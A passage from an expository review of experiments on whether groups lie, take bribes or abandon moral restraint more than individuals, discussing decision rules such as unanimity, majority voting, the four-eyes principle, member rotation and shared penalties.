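| The researchers | 40% | 35% | 67% |
| A charity | 37% | 30% | 43% |
| A charity that received the records | 27% | 18% | 28% |

When the researchers paid, the gap in dishonesty between groups and individuals was about 27 percentage points, as in Munich. The gap between groups and the benchmark was even larger because most people who decided alone were honest. When the charity paid, groups were not significantly more dishonest than individuals.

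Groups also gained less from lying when the charity paid. When the researchers paid, group members gained an average of €3.26 each from false reports, compared with €2.14 for people deciding alone. When the charity paid, group members gained €1.80 and individuals €2.26. When the charity also received the records, group members gained only €0.26 on average, partly because a fifth of the groups reported less than they had seen and so gave the charity extra money.

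Each condition had only about 30 decisions. In the two charity versions combined, 32% of individuals and 35% of groups over-reported. With samples this small, the true rate for groups could plausibly be from 14 points below the rate for individuals to 20 points above it. A 27-point shift is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. In both charity versions, groups also lied about 10 to 12 points more often than the benchmark. That could be chance, but the discussions may still have made lying somewhat more likely.

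The two conditions in the main charity comparison also differed from the start. In the first round, when everyone still decided alone, 52% of people in the individual condition over-reported, compared with 36% of those who would later join groups. This difference could make groups look more honest than they otherwise would, but Castillo and colleagues report that their results held after they adjusted for first-round behaviour.

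In the chats, members proposed fewer false numbers when the charity stood to lose, and their arguments were more often about honesty or the charity's needs. Castillo and colleagues think people did not want to be the one to suggest taking money from such a good cause. If so, the presence of others made people less willing to lie in this experiment, although it had helped people lie in Munich.

Groups might also have lied less because they were more generous to charities in general. To check this, the researchers ran an online experiment in which 41 individuals and 39 groups divided money between themselves and the charity, with no die roll to misreport. Groups and individuals kept similar amounts. Likewise, in the Cologne experiment on taking money from an association, pairs took about as much per member as individuals did. General generosity is therefore a poor explanation for the groups'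 greater honesty.

In another experiment, Matthias Sutter found no difference in lying between groups and individuals when the lies hurt another player rather than the researchers. Participants advised that player about two options and could earn more by giving bad advice. But this game is harder to interpret, because a participant who expects not to be believed can deceive by telling the truth.

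Leib and colleagues found that when group members agreed on one report, harm to a third party had no detectable effect on lying. This is weak evidence against the charity result because the estimate is extremely imprecise. Its margin of error runs from a reduction of about 25 points on the standardised scale to an increase of more than 55, which is easily wide enough to include an effect as large as the charity's. The estimate also comes from comparing different experiments, some of which harmed another participant rather than a charity.

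In their meta-analysis, Leib and colleagues classified the charity experiment as separate reports made at the same time, rather than as a joint decision, because each member had to type in a number. But the members had talked and had to agree. In that category, harm to a third party was associated with a fall of 70 points. This is too large to take literally, since the data came from only seven works, including the charity experiment. For committees that discuss a decision before signing it, the comparison within the charity experiment is more informative than either estimate.

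A charity can also make lying easier if it benefits from the lie. *Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* (Mokos, Fedor and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which pairs could cheat together. Participants were more dishonest when a charitable gift cost them nothing. A group of stewards is probably less likely to lie when its members can picture someone who would be worse off. Three managers may hesitate to propose a false figure that cheats a supplier they know. They may find it easier to overstate a payment agent's savings if the loss falls on thousands of shareholders, or if they can tell themselves that the extra budget will go to a good cause.

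### Does it matter whether members can talk?

Newer experiments also suggest that communication plays a large part. *Unethical Decisions and Coordination in Groups* (Dato, Feess and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which two people could each misreport the result of a two-outcome lottery, and earned money only if their reports matched. When they could talk first, nearly all pairs managed to agree. Some agreed to be honest, depending on how much their members disliked lying, but communication increased dishonesty overall, as did giving the pairs more information.

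Being in a group may make no difference to honesty when members cannot communicate. In *The Effect of Individual and Group Punishment on Individual and Group-Based Dishonesty* (2026), Zickfeld, Tønnesen and colleagues had more than 700 people in Britain play an online tax-reporting game, some only for themselves and others earning money as part of a group. The researchers had expected more dishonesty in groups but did not find it. *Punishing the whole group—not just the individual*, a summary from the team's research centre at Aarhus University, suggests that this was because members could not communicate. The summary describes no version in which they could, so this explanation is a guess. Peer Community In's *A slap on the wrist, for whom?* records that reviewers had already accepted the study's plan, so the researchers could not have picked this result after seeing the data.

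The pairs who rolled for doubles could not talk either, and they lied far more than individuals. But unlike people who only share earnings, the second players saw their partner's report before making their own, and they had to match it to be paid. A second player who saw a suspicious run of sixes could guess, without talking, that the partner was willing to lie. Together, these experiments suggest that people lie more in groups mainly when they can discover that the others are willing to lie too.

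### Do larger groups lie more?

Most experiments on lying use groups of two or three, so they provide little evidence about a board of five. Leib and colleagues found no effect of group size, but they could compare only pairs with trios. In *Honesty of Groups*, Muehlheusser, Promann and colleagues (2024) tested 1,677 people in Britain and the United States in groups of two to five that met by video. Each group watched a die roll and had ten minutes to agree on a number to report. Reports of 1 to 5 earned each member 50 pence per point, while reporting a 6 or failing to agree earned nothing.

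The analysis covers the 363 groups that reached agreement and could have gained by lying. The share that lied rose with group size:

| Group size | Groups that lied | Expected if one willing member were enough |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 16% | 16% |
| Three | 27% | 23% |
| Four | 36% | 29% |
| Five | 38% | 35% |

The trend is statistically significant, though the step from two to three members is not. That may be why a meta-analysis limited to pairs and trios found no effect. The last column shows what would happen if each person had about an 8% chance of proposing a lie and the others always accepted it. This rule accounts for most of the increase, because a larger group is more likely to include someone who proposes a lie. Members may also feel less guilty when more people share the decision, which is the explanation Muehlheusser and colleagues favour.

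A single willing member does not fully explain why groups lied, because they lied more often with each additional member who cheated when alone in a separate task. In Munich, by contrast, groups lied about equally often whatever their members had done before. The mix of men and women also mattered. Half of the all-male groups lied, compared with 19% of groups with exactly one woman. Women beyond the first made no consistent difference.

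All four rates are far below the 90% in Munich. The participants were about 40 years old on average and could see each other's faces, whereas those in Munich were university students who typed anonymously. Either difference might explain the gap, and no experiment has yet tested the two separately. Muehlheusser and colleagues did not test people alone on the same die task, so we cannot tell from their results whether even the groups of five lied more than individuals would have.

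Gerd Muehlheusser, Andreas Roider and Niklas Wallmeier compared lying by pairs and individuals in 2015. They found no overall difference, although all-male pairs lied more than all-female pairs. If lying rises with group size, experiments with pairs will tend to understate how dishonest a larger committee might be. Two managers who report honestly on a payment agent might not stay honest after three more join them, since only one newcomer has to suggest reporting a false number that looks better.

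## Does sharing a decision weaken restraint?

One person who suggests a lie can corrupt a committee, but only if the others go along. Under some decision rules, one member can act without the others' agreement. If any one of eight managers can tell a payment agent to skip a safety check, the other seven cannot prevent it. Each manager may also reason that someone else will give the instruction anyway, so holding back achieves nothing.

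Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested this reasoning on 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, who chose between money and the life of a mouse. All of them had seen a video of mice dying in a gas-filled cage. The 124 people who decided alone could save one healthy young mouse and earn nothing extra, or have it killed and receive €10. The other 128 formed 16 groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Group members chose at the same time, without talking, and anyone who chose killing received €10 whatever the others did. If even one member chose killing, all eight mice died. (The mice were surplus animals from laboratories, which normally kill them, so the experiment actually saved some. Participants learned this only afterwards.)

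Of those deciding alone, 46.0% chose killing, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. The difference is only just statistically significant. Everybody chose privately and collected their money in a sealed envelope, so the difference can't come from group members being harder to identify, a factor that seems to make groups compete more in the prisoner's dilemma.

All the mice in the 16 groups died, compared with 46% of those whose fate one person decided.

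### What the rule does by itself

The aggregation benchmark shows that almost all of that increase in deaths comes from the decision rule. If eight people each choose killing with probability *p* = 0.46, the rate among people deciding alone, the mice die with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸ = 1 − 0.54⁸, or 99.3%. Even with no change in behaviour, there was an 89% chance that the mice in all 16 groups would die.

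A member is pivotal only if the other seven refuse, which has probability (1 − *p*)⁷ = 0.54⁷, or 1.3%.

If the rule were reversed, so that the mice died only if all eight people chose killing, a single refusal would save them. The probability that they die would then fall to *p*⁸, or 0.2%.

| Rule | Mice die, if 46.0% choose killing | Mice die, if 58.6% choose killing | Chance that the mice survive if one given person refuses (at 46.0%) |
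|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for killing is enough | 99.3% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| All eight must vote for killing | 0.2% | 1.4% | 100% |

People chose killing 12.6 percentage points more often when they shared the decision, but this made almost no difference to the mice in Bonn, which would almost certainly have died anyway. There is less reason to expect such a rise when all eight people must agree to the killing, because nobody can then excuse a vote for it by saying that refusing would be useless.

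Sharing a decision may weaken restraint more than the experiment shows. People deciding alone could save one mouse, while a group member whose choice decided the outcome could save eight. If saving eight matters more to people than saving one, group members had a stronger reason to refuse and still did so less often. From the group members' choices and beliefs, Falk and colleagues estimated that only 8.9% would have chosen killing if they had decided alone about eight mice. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much people's feelings vary, so it is much less reliable than the 46%.

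### Did people think their choice mattered?

After choosing, group members estimated the probability that all seven others had refused. About half put it above 10%, and a quarter put it above 35%. Given how people actually chose, the correct figure was about 0.2%. Those who gave lower estimates were much more likely to have chosen killing.

Simple arithmetic could produce this pattern. Suppose someone would feel the death of eight mice as badly as losing €40. If they think they have a 35% chance of being pivotal, refusing is worth 0.35 × 40 = €14 to them on average, so they turn down the €10. If they think the chance is 10%, refusing is worth only €4, and they take the money. Not everyone reasoned this way, since 17.9% of those who were sure that their refusal would change nothing still refused.

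Participants' own choices or character could also shape their beliefs about others. Someone who has just taken the money might like to think that others did too, and kind people may expect kindness from others. Falk and colleagues checked for wishful thinking in a second experiment by paying 87 outsiders to guess how participants had behaved. The outsiders' average estimate was close to the participants' own, so participants probably did not adjust their beliefs to excuse themselves. Kinder people could still have been more optimistic about others, because that need not change the average.

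In this second experiment, people either kept €10 or gave €15 to a charity for children with cancer. When people were in groups of eight, the charity received €120 if everyone gave and nothing if anyone kept the money. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. None of the 15 groups made a donation.

Participants then unexpectedly had to choose once more. The share who kept the money rose by less than one percentage point among people deciding alone, but by 12.5 points in groups. Group members had just learned that somebody had destroyed the donation, and those who most lowered their estimate of the chance that their own choice would decide the outcome were more likely to keep the money the second time. This result tracks changes in the same people's beliefs and choices, so it is better evidence that beliefs affected behaviour, though it is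 still a correlation. It also suggests that a committee under such a rule could become less restrained with practice, as its members learn how little a refusal achieves.

Another 240 people chose one after another, and each could see what the earlier members of their group had done. About a third kept the money when the donation was still intact, but about 95% did once someone before them had kept it. People who went first behaved much like those deciding alone, with 43.3% keeping the money, but that share rose to 76.7% in the second round. People were more generous when they could see that their choice still counted, but a donation survived only if all eight members of a group preserved it, and only two of the 30 groups did so in each round.

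### When one well-meaning person is enough

The rule under which the mice were killed, that one person's choice is enough, would be dangerous even if nobody were selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and could each take the same irreversible step. Each judges its value separately and makes honest mistakes. If the step is harmful, someone who overestimates its value enough will still take it, as in the winner's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so earlier but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

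The probability that somebody acts is again 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *N* is the number of people and *p* is now the chance that any one person wrongly judges the step to be good. Suppose the step's true value is −1 and people's estimates of it have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each person then has a 16% chance of thinking the step worthwhile. If any of them can act alone, the chance that at least one does is about 50% with four people and 75% with eight.

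Everyone involved in this problem already means well, so choosing kinder stewards does not solve it, though it would have saved some mice in Bonn. Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should hold back more than their own judgement suggests. Someone who finds that nobody else has acted should ask what the others might have seen. In one version of their model, the only person able to act should go ahead whenever they estimate the value to be above zero, but each of two people should wait for an estimate above 0.54, and each of four for an estimate above 1. The presence of others who could act is therefore a reason for more caution here, whereas in Bonn it served as a reason for less.

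They also suggest a majority vote, whose outcome depends on the middle opinion rather than the most optimistic one. A group of five would take the same harmful step about 3% of the time by majority vote, compared with 58% if any member could act alone.

Requiring everyone's agreement would make the harmful step rarer still, but it would also block many good steps. If a step's true value is +1, each person has an 84% chance of recognising that it is good, and four people will all approve it only half the time. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

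The strongest objection to holding back is the example of whistleblowers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought they should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues concede that it is "not at all clear" that their principle would have improved history. But they reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included the public. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites their concession to defend acting alone. A company can partly avoid the conflict by preventing managers from sending money alone while still letting any one of them raise the alarm.

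### When one refusal is enough

If a harmful action needs everyone's agreement, any one person can prevent it by refusing, but each may decide that someone else will. If each member of a group of eight has a 46% chance of choosing killing, the chance that the other seven all choose it is 0.4%. Someone who wants the €10 could therefore take it and count on another member to save the mice, but the mice die if everyone does this.

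*When are groups less moral than individuals?* (Campos-Mercade, 2020) studied this problem with 378 participants in Hamburg. One, two or three people had €10 each, and any of them could pay €3 to make sure that a person with nothing received €5. Further payments added nothing. Participants were less likely to pay when others could do so. But a group is also more likely to include somebody willing to pay, so it was unclear whether the recipient would do better with a group or an individual.

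The effect of sharing a decision depended on how many people were willing to pay when alone. Campos-Mercade sorted participants into pools of six by whether they had paid when alone, and told them how many in their pool had done so. In groups of three, 40% of those who had paid alone paid again if most of their pool had also paid, compared with 60% if most had not.

When only one of the six people in the pool was a willing payer, recipients were 19 percentage points more likely to get their money from a group of two than from an individual, and 29 points more likely to get it from a group of three. When all six were willing payers, recipients were 18 points less likely to get it from a group of two than from an individual, and 9 points less likely to get it from a group of three. When five of the six were willing, recipients were about as likely to get their money from a group as from an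 individual.

Campos-Mercade found a similar turning point, at about 80%, in 80 studies of whether bystanders help a person in need. Unlike the laboratory result, this pattern would arise in part from random error alone, because a study that happens to overestimate how often lone individuals help also makes groups look worse by comparison.

These findings apply to a committee of managers when objecting has a personal downside, such as annoying the chair. If most managers would object when deciding alone, each may wait for someone else to object. The problem is smaller if the managers share the profit from the action, because then a manager who votes for it gains nothing if a colleague blocks it.

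*Institutions, Shared Guilt, and Moral Transgression*, a theoretical paper, raises a different concern about rules that require several supporters. The supporters may divide the guilt. If one person would give up €40 to avoid feeling guilty about an action, eight people who split that guilt equally would each bear only €5, and might all agree to the action for €10 each. A unanimity rule would then make each member more willing to agree, though the harm would still occur only if all eight did.

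### Does voting make people more selfish?

In 2022 Kajsa Hansson, Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög reported three experiments, with nearly 2,000 people, that tested whether majority voting makes people more selfish by diffusing responsibility. They found no evidence that it does. This counts against the idea that people behave worse whenever they share responsibility.

In the first experiment, 574 Swedish students chose between about $7.50 for themselves and 20 doses of measles vaccine for children. Some decided alone, while others voted in groups of 49, and the majority's choice applied to every member. The money was chosen by 21.1% of those deciding alone and 21.4% of voters. An experiment of this size could have missed a difference of about seven points, but probably not one as large as those found in Bonn.

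The second experiment used groups of five, whose members could take £1.50 each from a donation to charity. People took the money in 51% of decisions when they chose for themselves and 44% when the majority decided, so voting made them slightly less selfish. In the third, each member proposed an amount to take, and the group's middle proposal applied to everyone. Voters proposed about as much as people deciding alone. People who thought their choice was less likely to decide the outcome did not take more in either experiment.

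These results differ from the ones from Bonn, where people were paid under a different rule. In Bonn, each person who chose the selfish option received €10 whatever the others did. In the voting experiments, a selfish vote brought money only if it decided the outcome. Suppose someone feels the loss of a donation as badly as losing €20, and thinks there is a 20% chance that their choice will decide the outcome. Under the Bonn rule, the selfish option gives them a certain €10 against an average loss equivalent to 0.2 × 20 = €4, so they take the money. In a majority vote, a selfish vote gains them only 0.2 × 10 = €2 on average against the same €4 loss, so they vote for the donation. They would also choose the donation if they decided alone.

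So the main danger may come from giving people a private reward when each has little chance of preventing the harm, rather than from sharing the decision itself. Managers who each earn a commission on the transfers they approve are in much the same position as the people in Bonn, while managers who share one bonus and decide by majority are closer to the Swedish voters.

This calculation can't be the whole explanation, because some people seem to want uncertainty about what they have caused. In an earlier version of the mouse study, Falk and Szech (2016) let people who decided alone choose any probability, from zero to 100%, that their mouse would die. They received that percentage of €20, so a 30% chance of death earned them €6. Someone who considered each added percentage point of risk equally bad would choose either zero or 100%. More than 30% of participants chose something in between,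 and fewer people saved their mouse for certain than when the only options were killing or saving it.

Voting may also weaken people's restraint in acting on envy. Linköping University's *Envy influences the way we vote* describes a study that Hansson, Tinghög and others published in June 2026. Participants chose between an equal split, with 40 units of money each for themselves and another person, and a split that gave them the same 40 but gave the other person 50. Choosing the equal split denied the other person ten units and gained the participant nothing. In the larger of two samples, with 1,176 people, 56.7% of those deciding alone chose the equal split, compared with 67.9% under majority voting. Selfishness and generosity did not change.

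The researchers call this envy and suggest that people feel less responsible for a vote that is unlikely to be decisive. Some participants may have thought that equal shares were fair, and voting may have reminded them of that. In other groups, everybody voted but only one randomly chosen member's vote counted. Nautilus' *Envy at the Ballot Box* (2026) reports that their choices fell midway between those of majority voters and people deciding alone. Being in a group therefore seems to account for about half of the increase and majority rule for the rest. A spiteful vote costs the voter little or nothing, so feeling slightly less responsible could be enough to change it, while a choice between money and a child's vaccine may be harder to change.

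### Handing the choice to someone else

A person can also share responsibility by getting somebody else to make the selfish choice. John Hamman, George Loewenstein and Roberto Weber tested this in experiments published in 2010. Some participants repeatedly decided how much money to share with a recipient, while others hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases almost nothing. People who might have felt uncomfortable keeping everything could get nearly the same result without choosing it themselves.

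In an experiment Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher published in 2012, one player could choose a fair division of money, choose an unfair one, or hand the decision to a second player, who also gained from the unfair division. Players who lost out could then pay to reduce the other players' earnings. When the second player chose the unfair division, those who lost out punished mainly that player and largely spared the one who had delegated the decision. Bartling and Fischbacher concluded that avoiding blame is a strong motive for delegating.

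A director who wants to pay a supplier late might therefore leave the decision to a junior manager whose bonus depends on cash flow. The supplier will probably blame the manager, even though the director chose who would decide and what that person would gain from the delay. Punishing only the manager gives the director little reason to stop.

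## Which committee rules make groups more honest?

A company that does not trust one manager to act alone can apply the four-eyes principle, which requires at least two people to approve a decision. In theory, this is a powerful safeguard. If each of two people would independently approve a corrupt deal a quarter of the time, both would approve it only one time in 16. A company can also choose who sits on a committee, who sees what members report, who bears the consequences when a member lies, and how members vote.

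### Does a second approver prevent bribery?

Transparency International and the OECD have recommended the four-eyes principle against corruption. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found no existing evidence that it worked, and so tested it on 192 participants in Munich.

In each round of the experiment, a briber could send an official up to 12 points, and the official received three times that amount. An official who accepted the bribe then chose whether to do the briber a favour. The favour cost the official 4 points, earned the briber 16 and cost outsiders 24. If the bribe was 5 points and the official did the favour, each of them gained 11 points (15 − 4 for the official and 16 − 5 for the briber). The outsiders were other participants or, in two of the eight sessions, the charity Doctors Without Borders.

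An official could also take the money and do nothing. In a one-round game, a selfish official would do this, so nobody would offer a bribe. But the same people played together for ten rounds, so an official who returned favours could hope for more bribes.

In half of the sessions, two officials had to decide together. They first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they had a minute to chat. The corrupt deal failed if they never agreed, so either official could block it.

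| Who decided | Corrupt deals completed | Average bribe |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 25% | 3.2 points |
| Two officials, each receiving the full bribe | 47% | 3.6 points |
| Two officials splitting the bribe | 42% | 4.2 points |

Adding an official nearly doubled the rate of corruption, although the rate would have fallen to about 6% if the officials had chosen independently. Having to split the bribe lowered the rate by five percentage points, even though bribers sent more to compensate, but this difference was of borderline statistical significance.

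Either official could veto the corrupt deal, but one who initially opposed it usually gave in if the other favoured it. In pairs where each official received the full bribe, both initially favoured the deal in 24% of cases and they disagreed in another 32%. Nearly three quarters of those disagreements ended in a corrupt deal. If the first choices had been final, pairs would have been about as corrupt as single officials.

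The chat messages help explain why. Only 12% of the statements mentioned the harm to others, while 56% were about how to keep the bribes coming. One official urged a colleague to cooperate because "otherwise we won't get any profit in the next period(s)". Pairs also bargained better than lone officials, rewarding large bribes more often and small ones less often. Schikora estimates that a bribe of 8 points succeeded 56% of the time with one official and 72% with two who each received it in full. For a bribe of 2 points, the estimates are 15% and 9%. This fits the evidence that groups learn faster than individuals how to get what they want.

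The lone officials were not necessarily more honest, since some of them stopped a corrupt deal by keeping the bribe and giving nothing in return. Pairs and lone officials did not differ significantly in how often they accepted bribes, only in how often they returned the favour. The experiment also included only 28 pairs of officials.

In a second experiment with similar results, groups were more corrupt than individuals in both China and Germany, whether offering or receiving bribes (Frank, Li and colleagues, 2015, *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*). The only exception was German women, who were less corrupt in groups than alone. The public data set, *Converted data* (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015), covers 504 students.

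The principle worked better in *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), which applied it to the people offering the bribe. Requiring two people to agree made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. This conflicts with Frank and colleagues' findings for bribers, so it is unclear whether requiring a second signature makes a company less likely to pay bribes. As for recipients, both experiments suggest that two managers who regularly approve the same supplier's invoices could be easier to corrupt than one.

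### Does it help to choose honest members?

A second approver would be more useful if at least one of the two could be relied on to refuse. Gross and De Dreu (2020) tested for such people in *Rule Following Mitigates Collaborative Cheating and Facilitates the Spreading of Honesty*. Participants sorted 30 balls on a screen into two buckets, earning 5 cents for each ball in the blue bucket and 10 cents for each in the yellow one. The instructions said that "the rule is to put the balls in the blue bucket", but gave no reason for the rule and set no penalty for breaking it. A participant who put every ball in the blue bucket earned €1.50 less than one who put them all in the yellow bucket.

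The researchers classed people who obeyed more than the median as rule followers and the rest as rule violators. About two weeks later, 118 participants returned and played in pairs the game in which two people earn money by reporting the same die roll. Partners took turns reporting first and did not know how the other had sorted the balls. In another experiment, 168 people played in groups of four and changed partners every round.

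| Members | Rounds with a reported double |
|---|---|
| Two rule followers | 37% |
| One of each | 42% |
| Two rule violators | 58% |
| Four rule followers | 37% |
| Three rule followers, one violator | 38% |
| One rule follower, three violators | 50% |
| Four rule violators | 64% |
| *Expected from honest players* | *16.7%* |

Replacing a violator with a rule follower would reduce lying even if nobody influenced anyone else. Without any influence, mixed pairs should report doubles 47.5% of the time, midway between the other two kinds of pair, and groups with one rule follower and three violators should do so about 57% of the time. The actual rates were 42% and 50%, so the rule followers probably also made the violators more honest. Individual choices support this, since violators reported lower numbers and matched their partner less often when paired with a rule follower. Rule followers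 did not change significantly when paired with a violator.

These results are hard to reconcile with the Munich experiment on lying, where members' earlier honesty mattered little. One difference is that the Munich groups could chat, while a rule follower who sees only a partner's number does not have to answer arguments for lying. But the video groups in Britain and the United States could also talk, and they lied more with each additional member who had cheated when alone, so conversation does not always cancel out the effect of who is in the group.

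Selecting members with such a test would also be difficult. In a first experiment with 65 people, the correlation between obeying the bucket rule and reporting lower die rolls a week later was only −0.29. Candidates for a real committee would also have a reason to obey the rule if they knew what the test was for.

### Honest people with dishonest partners

Honest people can also tolerate lies that benefit them. In *Ethical Free Riding* (Gross, Leib and colleagues, 2018), 372 people in Amsterdam played the doubles game with die rolls shown on a screen, so the researchers could tell who lied. The money for any double that involved a lie came out of a charity donation. In one condition, participants could ask for a new partner after every three rounds.

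Pairs of liars almost never asked to separate. Honest players who reported first also preferred dishonest partners. They asked to leave 46% of the time when their partner had matched none of their three numbers, but only 11% of the time when the partner had matched all three. An honest partner would match all three less than once in 200 attempts, so these players had good reason to suspect a lie. They also had a financial reason to stay, since an honest first player could expect about €0.87 in extra earnings from three rounds with an honest partner and €5.25 with one who always matched.

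Gross and colleagues call this behaviour ethical free riding. About 29% of the participants in this condition were mostly honest, and nearly two thirds of those preferred a partner who lied. Honest players who reported second showed no such preference, perhaps because a dishonest partner could do much less for them. In a company, a manager may report truthfully and still receive a bonus that depends on a colleague's false figures. Appointing honest people to a committee is therefore not enough to keep it honest if they can profit by keeping quiet about others' lies.

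One option is to rotate members. Gross and colleagues compared pairs who stayed together for all 30 rounds with people who had to change partners every three rounds. A partner's lie made people in lasting pairs 39% more likely to lie next, but made people in rotating pairs 8% less likely to. Rotation also made it harder to coordinate on the best-paid lie, a double 6, which accounted for 38% of lies in lasting pairs and 9% in rotating ones.

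Rotation had a less impressive effect on the money earned by lying. Lasting pairs gained an average of €12.08 per three rounds from lying and rotating pairs €10.23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Rotating the managers who approve a payment agent's transfers might therefore break up a well-organised fraud but do little to reduce ordinary exaggeration. Research on bribery offers some support for rotation. Gross and colleagues cite an experiment by Klaus Abbink in which bribery was more common when people kept the same partner.

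Rule-breaking can spread even among people who don't share earnings. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) asked 7,033 online workers to follow a rule about which path to take through a Y-shaped maze, although they had a strong incentive to break it. Most obeyed, but seeing others break the rule made people more likely to break it. In Scientific American, the researchers who conducted the meta-analysis of group lying advise managers to look for early signs of dishonesty and act before it spreads.

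### Who should see what members report?

Whether making reports visible discourages lying may depend on who sees them. *Lies have long legs* (Battiston, Gamba and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment with 160 boy and girl scouts aged 12 to 17 at their summer camps. The scouts belonged to 31 patrols, small permanent teams that own equipment together and compete with other patrols.

Each scout sat alone in a tent, drew two amounts, each either €0 or €10, and wrote each on a separate card. One card stayed private. The patrol would later see the other card, along with the amount the scout had really drawn. A coin toss decided which card the scout was paid for, in coupons for a scouting shop. A scout who drew €0 but wrote €10 on the public card knew that the patrol would find out.

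Hardly any scouts cheated on a private card that paid only themselves. They cheated significantly more on the cards their patrol would see, though cheating was still uncommon. Whether the coupons went to the individual or the patrol made no significant difference, so a wish to earn more for the patrol does not explain the increase. Battiston and colleagues found the same effect of disclosure in a follow-up with school students of the same age.

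Some of the scouts may have wanted to seem daring. Battiston and colleagues cite research in which teenagers who thought antisocial classmates were "cool" later behaved more antisocially. Adults on a committee may care more about seeming trustworthy, but neither experiment included adults. The result also does not show that secrecy promotes honesty, because the experimenters could always check both cards.

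People generally lie less when someone outside their group can catch them. Battiston and colleagues cite experiments in which people cheated less when the experimenter could observe them or they had to announce their results publicly. Parents cheated less when their child was present. In another experiment, a bystander made no difference. These studies mostly concern people acting alone, but the German groups whose chats and die rolls went to a charity also gained very little from lying. A company that wants honest reports from its managers would probably do better to show the reports to an auditor than to circulate them among the managers.

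Records that circulate among colleagues can even help dishonest people find each other. *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma* (Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues, 2025) studied 378 students in Rome who could betray their partners in a lie. Each member of a group of six could take a certain 2 points or play a version of the doubles game with another member. If both players reported a 6, each earned 6 points. But if the first reported a 6 and the second reported a 5, the second took all 11 points and the first got nothing.

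Some participants saw only their current partner's last report, while others saw the last reports of everyone in their group who had played. Partners reported a double 6 in 39% of their games when they could see the group's reports, compared with 9% to 12% when they saw only their partner's. Second players were also less likely to betray a first player who had reported a 6. When the group's reports were visible, 25% undercut the first player, compared with at least 40% otherwise.

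By chance, the students in the public condition had already lied more when acting alone, which could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because people who lied more alone were also more likely to betray a partner, yet betrayal was rarest in this condition. A reputation for reporting high numbers seems to have marked someone as a reliable partner in lying.

### What if everyone pays for one person's lie?

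A company could give members a reason to restrain each other by making all of them suffer when any of them lies. In *Dishonesty as a Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, Jiang and Villeval (2022) ran an experiment in which lying could cost the whole group its earnings. In each of 20 rounds, participants in groups of three or six privately rolled a die three times and earned five tokens for every point they reported. Honest rolls average 3.5, and if the group's reports averaged more than 4, there was a 60% chance that everyone would lose that round's earnings.

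An honest person earns an average of 3 × 3.5 × 5 = 52.5 tokens a round before any penalty. If everyone reports only sixes, each person earns 90 tokens but keeps them only 40% of the time, for an average of 36. Widespread lying therefore leaves everyone worse off. But once the others have pushed the group over the limit, another exaggeration doesn't increase the risk of a penalty, and it still raises the liar's earnings if the group escapes one. As with the mice in Bonn, people can tell themselves that their own restraint would change nothing.

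The shared danger did not keep most groups honest. About half of the people in groups of six, and between 29% and 42% of those in groups of three, reported averages too high to plausibly be luck. More than 80% of participants earned less than they would have if everyone in their group had been honest. Participants did not lie less after losing a round's earnings, and some may have lied more to recover their losses.

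Larger groups faced the penalty more often. If everyone had been honest, they would have faced it less often, because extreme averages are less likely with more dice. Honest groups of three would have exceeded the limit in roughly 16% of rounds, and honest groups of six in roughly 10%. This supports the evidence from the video groups that lying increases with group size, although members here could not talk and did not have to agree.

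All of these groups faced the same kind of penalty, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have lied more without it. The online tax-reporting game gives better evidence on this. Aarhus University reports that the risk of punishment reduced cheating, and that punishing the whole group worked better than punishing only the person who cheated. The threat may have been more effective because a cheat who was caught had clearly brought the punishment on everyone, whereas in the dice game nobody could tell whose reports had pushed the group over the limit.

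Smaller rewards might also help. Leib and colleagues found more lying in experiments where groups could earn more from it, but this compares different experiments. In the original doubles experiments, the size of the prizes made no difference to lying, though paying one partner a fixed amount reduced it.

### How should members vote?

Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto, but even in an honest group, a member may have reasons not to use it. Suppose three jurors each have a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and guilt and innocence are initially equally likely. Conviction requires all three votes. A juror whose clue suggests innocence will affect the verdict only if the other two vote to convict. If those two are following their clues, there are two clues for guilt and one for innocence, so the defendant is probably guilty and the juror should vote to convict despite their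 own clue.

If everyone followed their clues, a jury that had to be unanimous would convict an innocent person only 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time, compared with 21.6% under majority rule. But if a third of those with a clue for innocence voted to convict anyway, the unanimity rule would convict an innocent person about 15% of the time. Unanimity would still be safer than a majority vote in which everyone followed their clues, but the difference would be much smaller.

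Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey tested this reasoning in experiments published in 2000. When conviction required a unanimous vote, many participants did vote to convict even though their own clue pointed to innocence. Similarly, a manager who doubts a transfer might approve it, assuming that two colleagues who saw no problem must be right.

In 2007 Gary Charness and Matthew Jackson reported that when groups played the stag hunt, the voting rule affected their choice more than the payoffs did. The experiment did not measure honesty, so it shows that voting rules can change behaviour but not which rule makes people lie less.

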